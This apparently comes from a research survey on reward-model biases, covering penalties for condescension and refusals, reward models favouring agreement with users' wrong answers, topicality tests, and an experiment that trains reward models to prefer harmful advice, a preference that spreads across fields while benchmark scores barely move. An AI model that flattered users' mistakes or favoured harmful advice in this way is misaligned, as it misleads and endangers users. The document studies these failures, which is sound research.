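No published study appears to have given a reward model condescending and respectful versions of the same answer and compared the scores. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. For example, a user might ask, "Why is my sourdough so dense?" The versions of the answer would differ only in their opening, and each would end with the same advice: "Dense loaves usually come from under-fermented dough. Let it nearly double in size before you bake it."

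| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Respectful | Many bakers run into this one: |
| Condescending, with critical wording | Most beginners fail to grasp this: |
| Condescending, with praise | Clever you for noticing this one: |

The basic comparison is between the respectful version and the critical one, which have the same length, facts and hedging, so none of these can explain a difference in score. The version with praise tests whether the reward model simply dislikes unpleasant words such as "fail". A model that lowers the score for "fail to grasp" but not for "Clever you" would be reacting to sentiment rather than condescension. Christian and colleagues give some reason to expect this. In their test of one-word answers, positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten reward models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. However,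 their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, which favours positive words anyway, so the result may not hold for ordinary answers.

Researchers would need many such pairs, and existing methods could help to produce them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to remove one feature from a text with the smallest possible edit. Code checked that the feature was gone, a second language model checked that the meaning had survived, and rejected edits were retried. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how much the edit changed a classifier's prediction. Code can't recognise condescension, so a test of tone would need people to confirm that each pair differed in the intended way.

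The rewriting instructions matter too. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes a template that tells a language model to change one named attribute of a response and nothing else, but also to make the response better overall. This suits the template's purpose, which is to find a reward model's failures, but it would spoil a measurement of tone.

Because condescension depends on the reader, the test should also change who is asking. The same three answers could follow "I've just started baking" in one prompt and "I run a bakery" in another. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, used a related design on language models that take spoken input. They kept the words of each prompt fixed and produced 48 versions that varied the speaker's accent, emotion and gender, to test whether the answers changed in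 tone, among other things. If a reward model penalized "Most beginners fail to grasp this" equally for the novice and the professional, it would probably be reacting to the phrase alone.

A profile could also state what the user wants. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, includes profiles of users who like warm, encouraging responses and others who like humble, tentative ones. A similar profile could describe a user who doesn't want moral advice.

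Finally, people would have to choose between the same answers, because a penalty can be too large or too small. If 80% preferred the respectful version, for example, its score should be about 1.39 higher.

Rewarding warmth would not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give a response a "love" reaction. It was trained on data from a million conversations with Meta AI, a tenth of which had such a reaction. The responses it scored highly were often emotional, empathetic farewells, such as one that told the user to "Keep shining your light!" Some people would find this comforting and others patronising. The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

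### What a vote against a refusal means

Without a direct test, the closest evidence comes from comparisons in which one response refuses or moralises. The figures below are from Movva and colleagues, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
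| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions without turning to ethical or systemic critique | +36 |
| PRISM | Avoids moral and political judgments and controversial topics | +8 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 |

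On Chatbot Arena, a change of −31 means the refusal won about 34.5% of the time. Movva and colleagues print several of the refusals that showed this feature most strongly. One is a bare apology, another says the model doesn't feel comfortable with the request, and a third calls the scenario potentially exploitative and begins to explain why. Each competing response did what the user asked, often with sexual or otherwise harmful content. Someone who voted against the third refusal may have disliked the moral explanation or only wanted the story.

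Suppose that every refusal in such a dataset also lectures. A 34.5% win rate then fixes only the sum of two weights:

lecturing weight + missing-answer weight = ln(0.345/0.655) = −0.64

The same difficulty arose with hedging and deflection. To separate the weights, people would have to compare a bare refusal with a lecturing refusal of the same request. Neither gives an answer, so the missing answer can't affect the choice. If people preferred the lecturing refusal 40% of the time, the lecturing weight would be −0.41 and the missing-answer weight −0.23. If they preferred it half the time, the lecturing weight would be zero, meaning the lecture had no effect on users' votes.

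The smaller penalty for one-sentence refusals is not enough to conclude that people mind a refusal less when it comes without a lecture. The two responses differed on this feature in only 4% of pairs, and only seven of the dataset's 22 features had a statistically reliable link with votes. In some of those pairs, the other response may have been a longer refusal, in which case voters weren't choosing between a refusal and an answer.

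There is better evidence that many Arena users wanted the forbidden content. Responses without sexual or intimate descriptions were at a 14-point disadvantage. This effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, so a dislike of refusals or their tone can't fully explain why users chose such content. The finding doesn't show how much tone matters when a model refuses a harmless question.

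People in PRISM may have disliked either being denied an opinion or the suggestion that they shouldn't have asked for one. The negative weight on refusal language in Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM is ambiguous for the same reason. Responses in the dataset that avoided mentioning that they came from an AI had an advantage of 8 points, and those that avoided the phrase "As an AI" had an advantage of 5. But both kinds of wording often introduce a refusal, so responses that used them may have lost because of the refusal.

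In the safety datasets, HH-RLHF's annotators disfavoured engaging with violent or illegal requests, and PKU-SafeRLHF's disfavoured fulfilling harmful ones even more strongly. If the refusals they preferred often included moral explanations, a reward model could learn to reward lecturing along with refusing. HH-RLHF's annotators also slightly preferred responses that expressed emotions or moral judgments, which is consistent with this, but that description doesn't separate the two. In PRISM, where people often raised contested subjects themselves, they slightly preferred responses that avoided moral judgments.

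Community Alignment has the clearest evidence about unrequested moralising. Practical suggestions had a 36-point advantage over ethical and systemic critique, which doesn't reflect a dislike of refusals because the responses hardly ever refuse. This was one of the features on which annotators differed most, but only about 4% would favour the critiques if individual weights follow a bell curve with the spread that Movva and colleagues estimate. However, a response that turns to ethics usually has less practical detail, and a critique can be off the subject without being condescending. People might have welcomed the same ethical point at the end of a full, useful answer.

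### An experiment with politeness

Puri and Prakash trained reward models to prefer polite answers, as a control for an experiment on harmful advice. They used 1,000 pairs of sound answers to medical questions and labelled the politer answer in each pair as chosen. Before training, the reward model built on Llama preferred the politer answer in 40% of pairs, so it had no strong preference.

The politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedges. An exclamation mark appeared in 41% of them and in none of the other answers. The politer answers also tended to be less specific. When one user asked about headaches every afternoon at work, the politer answer offered thanks and sympathy, and recommended water, breaks and a doctor if the headaches persisted. The other gave much the same advice but named caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes. A reward model trained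 on these pairs could learn to favour any combination of warmth, length, hedging, exclamation marks and vagueness.

There is evidence that the reward model learned, in part, to favour hedging. On a separate set of advice, Puri and Prakash found that the correlation between differences in score and differences in the number of hedges rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 afterwards. A developer who wanted a more courteous reward model might therefore also get one that favours tentative answers more, whether or not the doubt is warranted.

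The researchers tested the trained models on pairs of sound and harmful advice, but not on new pairs that differed in politeness, so their results don't show whether a preference for polite medical answers extends to law or finance. A polite answer can also seem disrespectful. For example, a patient who asked a plain question about dosage may find "I can see how frustrating that must be" patronising.

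Worryingly, the training also led the model to score some harmful advice above sound advice. The original Llama-based model never did this in 799 test pairs, but the politeness-trained version did in 9.5% of them, and in 22% of those on medical questions. Updating all of the model's weights instead of training a small add-on raised the overall figure to 19.4%. The researchers suggest that the harmful answers may have scored well because they were more reassuring and contained more hedges. For example, a doctor who tells an anxious parent that no examination is needed may sound kinder than one who insists on one. The effect nearly disappeared on broad, open-ended questions, such as a request for philosophical thoughts, where the trained model preferred the harmful answer in only 0.1% of pairs.

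### Agreement with a user's mistake

A response that avoids talking down to people might also avoid correcting them. Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. Is that right?" A good response has to correct the user, though it can do so respectfully.

Sharma and colleagues (2024) reported that reward models often prefer responses that agree with the user to correct ones. Fein and colleagues cite this finding and tested for the same preference in the five reward models they used for length and hedging. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message and scored the possible responses again. Because the model had already ranked the correct answer first, a switch to the user's wrong answer was probably due to the suggestion.

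| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The ideal figures would be 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always favored the correct answer when the user suggested it, but it also switched from the correct answer to a wrong one more than half the time when the user suggested the wrong one. Its scores clearly responded to what the user believed. DeBERTa's result is harder to interpret, because it switched away from the correct answer in about 40% of cases even when the user had suggested that answer. Much of its apparent agreement with users may therefore be instability, since any change to the prompt could alter a ranking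 that was only narrowly right. Instability may also explain some of the other models' errors, as Skywork-Llama-8B switched away from the correct answer 10.7% of the time when the user supported it.

The connection between these results and condescension is only a hypothesis. Suppose that every correction in the training comparisons is condescending, and that annotators choose a response that agrees with the user over a correction 60% of the time. The reward model's weights for correcting and for condescension must then add up to −0.41. If the model splits this total evenly, a respectful correction will score 0.20 below agreement and have a 45% chance of being chosen, even though annotators might never have objected to a respectful correction.

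Other explanations for favoring agreement don't depend on a dislike of condescension. Annotators who share the user's false belief will choose agreement because they think it is correct. A reward model may also treat the user's suggestion as evidence, which is sensible for questions it can't answer but causes errors on those it can. Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the users in their prompts stated no belief, plan or diagnosis that the harmful advice could agree with.

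Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two reward models on comparisons that differ only in whether the corrections are condescending or respectful. Annotators would label both sets from scratch, choosing between each correction and a response that agrees with the user. If condescension is responsible, the model trained on respectful corrections should prefer the user's wrong answer less often. The wording should make little difference if annotators are making the same mistakes as the user.

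## Topicality: whether the answer is about the question

Topicality is a relation between the response and the prompt, so nobody can judge it from the response alone. Advice to let dough nearly double in size before baking is useful to someone with dense sourdough, but not to someone with a tax question. By contrast, a reader can count a response's words or find its hedges without seeing the prompt. A reward model receives both texts and could learn to compare them, but it will learn to do so in training only if the comparison helps predict annotators' choices better than the responses alone.

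### What annotators preferred

Movva and colleagues found that the two most consistent preferences were for direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. The win-rate changes below hold length constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mixture | Answers the prompt directly with relevant content | +41 | 7% |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 24% |
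| PRISM | Addresses a prompt about abortion with substantive information | +11 | 4% |
| Reddit | Answers the prompt directly with relevant information | +8 | 18% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives apologies, refusals or pleasantries that don't address the prompt | −3 | 26% |
| PRISM | Lacks substantive, on-topic information on Israel and Palestine | −18 | 2% |

These descriptions cover directness, detail and willingness to answer as well as topicality. The Community Alignment feature also appeared earlier as evidence about unrequested moralising, since a response that turns to ethics both lectures the user and strays from the question. The small effect in HH-RLHF makes sense because its annotators often preferred refusals to dangerous requests, and a refusal counts here as failing to address the prompt. In PRISM, similarity to the prompt had the second-largest weight of the twelve features that Chen and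 colleagues measured.

### Why adding the prompt did not help

If people care whether an answer fits the question, their choices should be easier to predict with the question than without it. Movva and colleagues tested this by adding the prompt to the response embeddings they had used to predict choices. The table compares the AUCs.

| Dataset | Responses alone | Responses with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
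| Chatbot Arena | 0.712 | 0.713 |
| PRISM | 0.674 | 0.687 |
| Community Alignment | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| Reddit | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.647 | 0.645 |

The prompt made almost no difference to the predictions, and on two datasets it made them slightly worse. The researchers suggest this is because responses often repeat the important details of the prompt. An answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" already reveals the user's destination and budget.

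Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point to a different feature of the data in *RRM*: both responses in a training pair are always on-topic. If two answers address the question equally well, their topicality cancels like any other shared trait, and the choice depends on something else. "Always" is too strong, because the responses in 24% of Community Alignment pairs differ in how directly they answer. But even in those pairs, the difference is usually visible from the response alone. For example, a reader can recognise an ethical critique without knowing what the user asked.

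The method may also have been unsuited to the task. The predictor was a logistic regression, which applies one weight to each number in the embedding, whatever the prompt. It could use the match between prompt and response only if the embedding model had already encoded that match, but such models mainly encode what a text is about. The small gain on HH-RLHF from adding explicit interaction terms between prompt and response fits this explanation. A cleaner test would train the same reward model twice, once with the prompts and once without.

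If either of the first two explanations is right, a reward model could predict annotators' choices well without comparing the answer to the question. The answer about Rome would then score just as well for a user who had asked about Oslo.

One remedy is to measure separately how well the response matches the prompt and give the result to the reward model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, did this with ten language models trained on HH-RLHF. They added four features for each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect on its own, so similarity can't explain the whole gain. Part of the improvement may also reflect a weak starting point, since the ordinary reward model that Movva and colleagues trained had reached 0.789 on a filtered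 version of the same dataset. Similarity is also a crude measure of topicality, because a response can score highly by repeating the question.

### Avoiding a subject or staying on the subject

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win-rate change of −34 points, which means they won about 33% of the time. Training a reward model on these choices would tend to lower the score it gives any response that mentions the subject.

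After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A beginner who wanted help building a website, for instance, got advice about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. The researchers doubt that the annotators simply didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. Other features in the dataset also support irrelevance as the explanation. Responses did worse when they emphasised community ties (by 20 points), technological solutions (19) or economics (14). The instruction to express diverse values probably led the model that wrote the responses to raise all these subjects unasked.

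Irrelevance probably doesn't fully explain the penalty, though. Its size varied with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that taste played a part. About 10% of annotators favoured responses that emphasised sustainability, if individual weights follow a bell curve with the mean and spread that the researchers estimate. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response named environmental concerns, which is a relevant answer. The annotator may have found the winning answer, about wellbeing and work-life balance, more convincing.

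Suppose, however, that irrelevance does explain the whole penalty. A reward model could still learn the wrong lesson from it. Give it one weight for mentioning sustainability and another for digressing from the prompt. In the training pairs, every mention of sustainability is a digression, so, as with hedging and deflection, the choices determine only a sum:

sustainability weight + digression weight = ln(0.33/0.67) = −0.71

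The table compares three ways of dividing this total. The first test repeats the training situation, in which a user wants an outfit for a formal event. In the second, a user asks how to reduce a household's carbon footprint, and one response answers while the other avoids the subject. The third uses the formal outfit again, but the digression is about time management.

| Sustainability weight | Digression weight | Outfit: sustainability digression wins | Carbon footprint: answer on the subject wins | Outfit: time-management digression wins |
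|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.71 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| −0.35 | −0.35 | 33% | 50% | 41% |
| 0 | −0.71 | 33% | 67% | 33% |

In the first row, the reward model has learned to avoid the subject. It predicts the training choices well, but it scores an evasive answer higher when a user asks about carbon emissions. In the last row, it has learned to stay on the subject. A reward model that ignores the prompt can only learn to avoid the subject, because it cannot detect when an answer digresses.

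Prompts like those in the last two tests would separate the two lessons if annotators judged enough of them. Prompts where sustainability is one reasonable consideration among several, such as whether to replace a gas boiler, would also help, but they are harder to label because some users want to hear about emissions and others only about cost. Movva and colleagues present the problem as a risk for developers to guard against, and did not test whether a reward model trained on this dataset penalises sustainability when it is relevant.

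### Swapping or removing the prompt

A developer can test how much a reward model depends on the prompt by keeping two responses fixed and changing the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two datasets it was trained on. They measured the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses under the original prompt and under randomly drawn ones. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so most of each gap came from the responses.

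That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a clear paragraph is clearer than a muddled one whatever the user asked, and instructions for a crime are harmful under any prompt. Neither response fits a random prompt, so there is also no correct ranking to check against. A more demanding test uses a new prompt that should reverse the ranking. Suppose one response is a packing list for Norway in January and the other is a list for Sicily in July. A reward model scores the Norwegian list 3 points higher for a traveller to Norway, which is correct, but also 1 point higher for a traveller to Sicily. The destination does affect the scores, but under the Bradley–Terry rule the model still predicts a 73% chance that the traveller to Sicily would choose the Norwegian list.

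Mao and colleagues divide such gaps into a part that depends only on the responses, the prompt-free gap, and a part that depends on the prompt as well. They define the prompt-free gap as the number d for which

average over prompts of σ(score gap under the prompt − d) = 1/2

where σ is the logistic function. After subtracting d, the model has no preference between the two responses on average. If both destinations are equally likely, d is 2 in the packing example, because σ(3 − 2) and σ(1 − 2) average exactly one half. What remains is +1 for Norway and −1 for Sicily. The prompt-related part is thus correct for both travellers, but a general preference for the Norwegian list, perhaps because it is longer, outweighs it for one of them.

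This average weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses, so a question about tax would hardly affect the result for packing lists. The average always falls as d rises, so a computer can find d by trial and improvement. The calculation doesn't need a second reward model.

The researchers then use the prompt-free gaps to decide what the reward model trains on. At each step, they calculate the gap for a batch of comparisons, train on those where it is small, and return the rest for later. They report that this improved on strong baselines, both in how well the reward models handled new material and in the policies trained with them. They reason that a large prompt-free gap indicates a prejudice, such as a preference for length. That will often be right, but when annotators compare safe advice with dangerous advice, they may want a large gap under every prompt,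 and the method postpones those comparisons too.

A simpler test is to remove the prompt. If a reward model agrees with 75% of held-out human choices with the prompt and 72% without it, the responses alone account for most of its success. But an empty prompt is unlike anything in training, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the question.

A sound test of topicality keeps the prompt fixed and compares the score of a response written for it with the score of one written for a different prompt. Comparing a single response's scores under the right prompt and a wrong one isn't enough, because scores can include an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt. A fall from 8 points to 3 might therefore have nothing to do with the response.

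### What the Focus subset measures

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a public test of this kind, the Focus subset, with 495 prompts from people's real conversations with AI systems. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and responses to the altered prompts served as off-topic responses to the original. If a user wanted a poem about autumn in Kyoto, for example, an off-topic response might be a good poem about spring in Kyoto. The reward model has to score one ordinary response above three off-topic ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

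The scores below are percentages for some of the reward models and general language models that the researchers tested. The general models acted as judges, either choosing the best response or rating each one. Their mathematics scores come from another subset of the same benchmark.

| Model | Type | Focus | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4 | 77.6 |
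| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | 96.0 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General model | 86.2 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General model | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 80.5 | 89.8 |

The best reward model scores 98.4%, which means about eight mistakes in 495 prompts. Its ability to tell whether an answer is about the question is less certain than this score suggests, given how the other models rank. A reward model with three billion parameters beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 15 points, although Gemini is far better at judging mathematics and surely understands what users are asking for.

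One possible explanation is that general models are more lenient towards a good response that slightly misses the request. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers checked the method of producing off-topic responses and not every response. Wrong labels can't be very common, however, unless the reward models have picked up on whatever makes those labels wrong. The most worrying possibility is that the two kinds of response also differ in style or quality, because the ordinary ones answer what a person wrote and the off-topic ones answer a machine's altered version. A reward model could then tell them apart without the prompt.

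Testing the models on Focus with the prompts removed would help settle this. If Skywork's accuracy fell to about 25%, its high score would depend on comparing the answer with the question. If it stayed at 80%, most of the score would reflect differences between the responses.

Even a sound Focus score would not resolve the sustainability problem. An answer about formal outfits that drifts into recycling is still mostly about outfits, whereas an off-topic response in Focus answers a different request entirely. The subset also wasn't designed to test whether a reward model avoids a particular subject when users ask about it.

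A high score is also weak evidence about a reward model's other judgments. Puri and Prakash retrained the same Skywork model to prefer harmful advice in one field. Training on financial advice made it prefer the harmful answer in 97.6% of test pairs across eight fields, and training on medical advice did so in 87.6%. Its Focus score fell only to 97.6% and 97.2%, respectively. Harmful advice can be entirely on-topic, so this isn't a flaw in the test, but a developer who checked only Focus would have seen almost no change.

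Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on various tasks, and found that the models' scores on Focus correlated less closely with the results than their scores on most other subsets. They attribute this to the tasks, none of which directly tested whether responses kept to the question.

### Training on mismatched pairs

If ordinary comparisons seldom test topicality, developers can create some that do. Liu and colleagues did so without asking annotators for any new judgments. They took each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, then borrowed the two responses from each of two other randomly selected prompts. Simple rules supplied the labels:

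- Between the prompt's own two responses, the annotator's choice stands.
- Either of the prompt's own responses beats any borrowed one.
- Two borrowed responses tie, so the target is a probability of 50%.

Each original comparison yields fourteen more. Eight pair one of the prompt's own responses with one borrowed from other prompts, and the prompt's own response wins. The other six pair two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties. For example, when the prompt is about reducing a carbon footprint, an answer about emissions beats a borrowed response that recommends a black tuxedo, which counteracts any tendency to avoid the subject of emissions. When the prompt is about mending a bicycle, both of those responses are borrowed, so they tie, and the reward model learns that neither subject is better in itself.

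The researchers began with 700,000 comparisons from a mixture that included HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. From Gemma-2-9b-it, they trained a reward model that takes both responses together and returns the probability that one is better. They then ran it on a random half of the new comparisons and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the originals gave 2.4 million comparisons, so the first reward model must have been that far off on roughly a third of the sample. Ties probably account for many of these errors, because the model would often have rated one response clearly better when both were equally off topic.

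A second reward model, trained on the enlarged set, did better overall on the original RewardBench.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | With mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The largest gain was on Chat Hard, which *RewardBench* (2024) describes as containing trick questions and responses to subtly different instructions. Chat Hard is the part most like Focus, and the ordinary reward model had barely beaten guessing on it. The Reasoning score fell by about four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why the score didn't improve but not why it fell.

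Policies improved as well. The researchers used the reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained the policies on those pairs by direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares responses with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

Much of this improvement may have come from separating length from quality, not from topicality. ODIN, which does only that, reached 48.3% on the same test. Leaving out the ties still gave 51.7%, so they contributed little. This is surprising because a tie is the most direct evidence that features such as length and bold type don't matter by themselves.

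The arithmetic of ties suggests a possible reason. If the longer of two on-topic answers wins 60% of the time, length is worth 0.41 points. Adding an equal number of ties would lower the average win rate to 55% and the weight to 0.20. But a network that can recognise when both responses are irrelevant could learn to score them equally and keep the full 0.41 for ordinary pairs. A separate experiment suggests that the method as a whole does weaken features like length. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses in training. The reward model trained with mismatched pairs was then less likely than the ordinary one to select responses that began this way.

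The labelling rules are sometimes wrong. They assume that even a rejected response is better than one written for another prompt, but a refusal written for another prompt may be the best available reply to a dangerous request. The rules rank that refusal below a response that explains how to commit a crime. Accuracy on Safety rose anyway, so such cases evidently did not outweigh the benefit of the rules.

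Random borrowing has a more basic limitation: most borrowed responses are about a different subject entirely. A reward model can reject a tuxedo recommendation under a question about carbon emissions by checking whether the subjects match, without learning whether an answer on the right subject does what the user asked. The borrowed responses also don't include answers that start on topic and then digress, such as an outfit recommendation that spends its last paragraph on recycling. To teach a reward model about such digressions, a developer could add the same paragraph to answers to two prompts, one that calls for it and one that doesn't, and have annotators compare each answer with and without it.

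## Transfer to new domains, annotators and writing models

Developers use a reward model mostly on material that no annotator has compared. The subject may be new, as when a model trained on forum posts scores medical advice. The readers may be new, with tastes the original annotators didn't share. Or the responses may come from a language model whose writing never appeared in the training comparisons. A learned pattern can hold under one of these changes and fail under another. A preference for brevity, for instance, might carry over from mathematics to cooking and still be wrong for a new group of readers who like detail.

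### From Reddit posts to the news

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of transfer between subjects in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a policy. The policy then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without any training on news. People rated its summaries almost as highly as the reference summaries that came with the articles. At similar lengths, its summaries also nearly matched those of T5, a language model trained on news summaries.

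The reference summaries set a low standard, because annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The result also concerns the policy, which never received a score for a news summary during training. Stiennon and colleagues report that the reward model also generalised to new datasets. That is plausible for this task, since a good summary has to be accurate and cover the main points whether it describes a forum post or a news story. Transfer is more worrying when the reward model has learned an undesirable preference.

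### From harmful advice in one field to seven others

Puri and Prakash studied how far such a preference spreads. They further trained Skywork-Llama-8B on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, and always labelled the harmful answer as chosen. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both answers attribute the seizure to the fever, but the sound one advises having the child seen that day, while the harmful one says a trip to hospital is usually unnecessary.

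The design makes several simple explanations unlikely. The harmful answers were slightly shorter than the sound ones and hedged about as often, so an existing bias toward longer or more hedged answers would not have favoured them. Half of the harmful answers urged a dangerous action and half discouraged a necessary one, so the reward model could not succeed just by favouring action or inaction. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so the result is also unlikely to come from one model's writing habits.

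Before this training, the reward model scored the sound answer higher in every test pair. The table shows the share of pairs in which it scored the harmful answer higher afterwards.

| Field of the test pairs | Trained on medicine | Trained on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99% | 97% |
| Finance | 83% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 97% | 100% |
| Sport | 95% | 98% |
| Careers | 86% | 98% |
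| Technology and security | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% |
| Average outside the training field | 86.0% | 97.3% |

The paper gives two different totals for the model trained on finance, 97.6% and 95.5%, but the results for the eight fields average 97.6%. Skywork-Qwen-8B behaved similarly, with totals of 91.5% after training on medicine and 95.7% after training on finance.

Relationship advice changed least after medical training. The original model also favoured sound advice by the widest margin in that field, 43.6 points, compared with 31.0 for home safety. The starting margin doesn't fully explain how much each field changed, because legal advice started with a wider margin than career advice but changed more.

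The change would have been hard to detect with a standard benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial training and to 78.5% after medical training, both still higher than the unmodified Skywork-Qwen-8B's 77.9%. Accuracy on the safety subset fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, respectively, but the retrained models still ranked most of those responses correctly. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. The training data contained only plausible bad advice, and the preference for it seems to have generalized to other subjects more easily than to other kinds of harm.

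### Open-ended questions

The researchers also wrote pairs of answers to eight broad questions on topics such as boredom, a single wish and ruling the world. The original model preferred the harmful answer in 0.5% of these pairs. The rate rose to 16.9% after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. It varied widely between questions. On one about a husband, it was 69% after medical training and 90% after financial training, while on one about historical figures it was 0% and 3%.

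The score gaps suggest that the preference did not spread much less to open-ended questions than to advice, although these rates suggest that it did. The table shows each gap as the harmful answer's average score minus the sound answer's. It includes the model trained to prefer polite medical answers because even that harmless training made the gaps much smaller.

| Test pairs | Original model | Trained on politeness | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
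|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −35.9 | −2.0 | +5.4 | +3.6 |
| Finance | −37.3 | −3.5 | +1.1 | +5.4 |
| Other six fields | −37.2 | −3.0 | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| Open-ended questions | −31.8 | −6.6 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

Compared with politeness training, training on harmful medical advice moved the gap by about 7 points in medicine and about 5 points everywhere else, including on the open-ended questions. Training on harmful financial advice moved it by about 9 points in finance and about 6 elsewhere. The preference therefore affected open-ended questions almost as much as the other fields of advice. Fewer open-ended pairs changed order because the sound answers started with a larger lead. The politeness-trained model is only a rough baseline because it was also trained on medical questions, but the comparison shows that counting reversed pairs can understate how widely a preference spreads.

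### What changed at the last token

The score w · h, the product of the output weights and the last token's representation, equals the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. In Skywork-Llama-8B, training hardly changed either length, so to a close approximation

score = 144 × cos(angle)

The score is zero at an angle of 90° and positive at smaller angles. The average scores below follow from the lengths and angles that Puri and Prakash measured.

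| Training | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Average score, sound | Average score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

At the one token position from which the model computes the score, the angle between the representations of a sound answer and a harmful one fell from 27.6° in the original model to about 4° after each of the three kinds of training. When averaged over all the tokens in a response, the representations were 29° apart originally and still at least 22° apart after training.

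This compression came before the change in preference. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the two angles to w had already shrunk by about 70%, but the model preferred the harmful answer in only 8.1% of pairs with medical training and 3.3% with financial training. The answers were then so close that a further turn of a few degrees reversed their order. Politeness training produced the same compression, but the model still preferred the sound answer in about nine pairs out of ten. The compression therefore comes from training on a narrow set of pairs, while the reversal depends on harmful labels.

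A reversal may not require compression. The researchers also used direct preference optimisation on the same pairs to train the Llama language model from which the reward model was built. After training, the language model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 66.8% to 71.2% of test pairs, up from 24.8%, while its representations of the two answers moved further apart. As a cleaner test, Puri and Prakash propose retraining the reward model while penalising any loss of its original margins.

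All 1,000 labels in this experiment favoured harm. In ordinary annotation, occasional harmful choices would be mixed with mostly sound ones, and the sound answer would still score higher. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate tampering, or about a batch of data with a consistent fault, than about scattered mistakes. The researchers also ran almost every configuration only once, used two reward models from the same laboratory, and didn't train a policy on the altered scores.

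### Arena votes and unsafe responses

Real votes can contain a consistent fault of this kind. Chatbot Arena users, for example, prefer harmful responses to refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Arena votes and tested it on the safety subset of RewardBench 2. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Because it scored so far below chance, it must have learned to favour unsafe responses, and it did so on prompts from outside the Arena.

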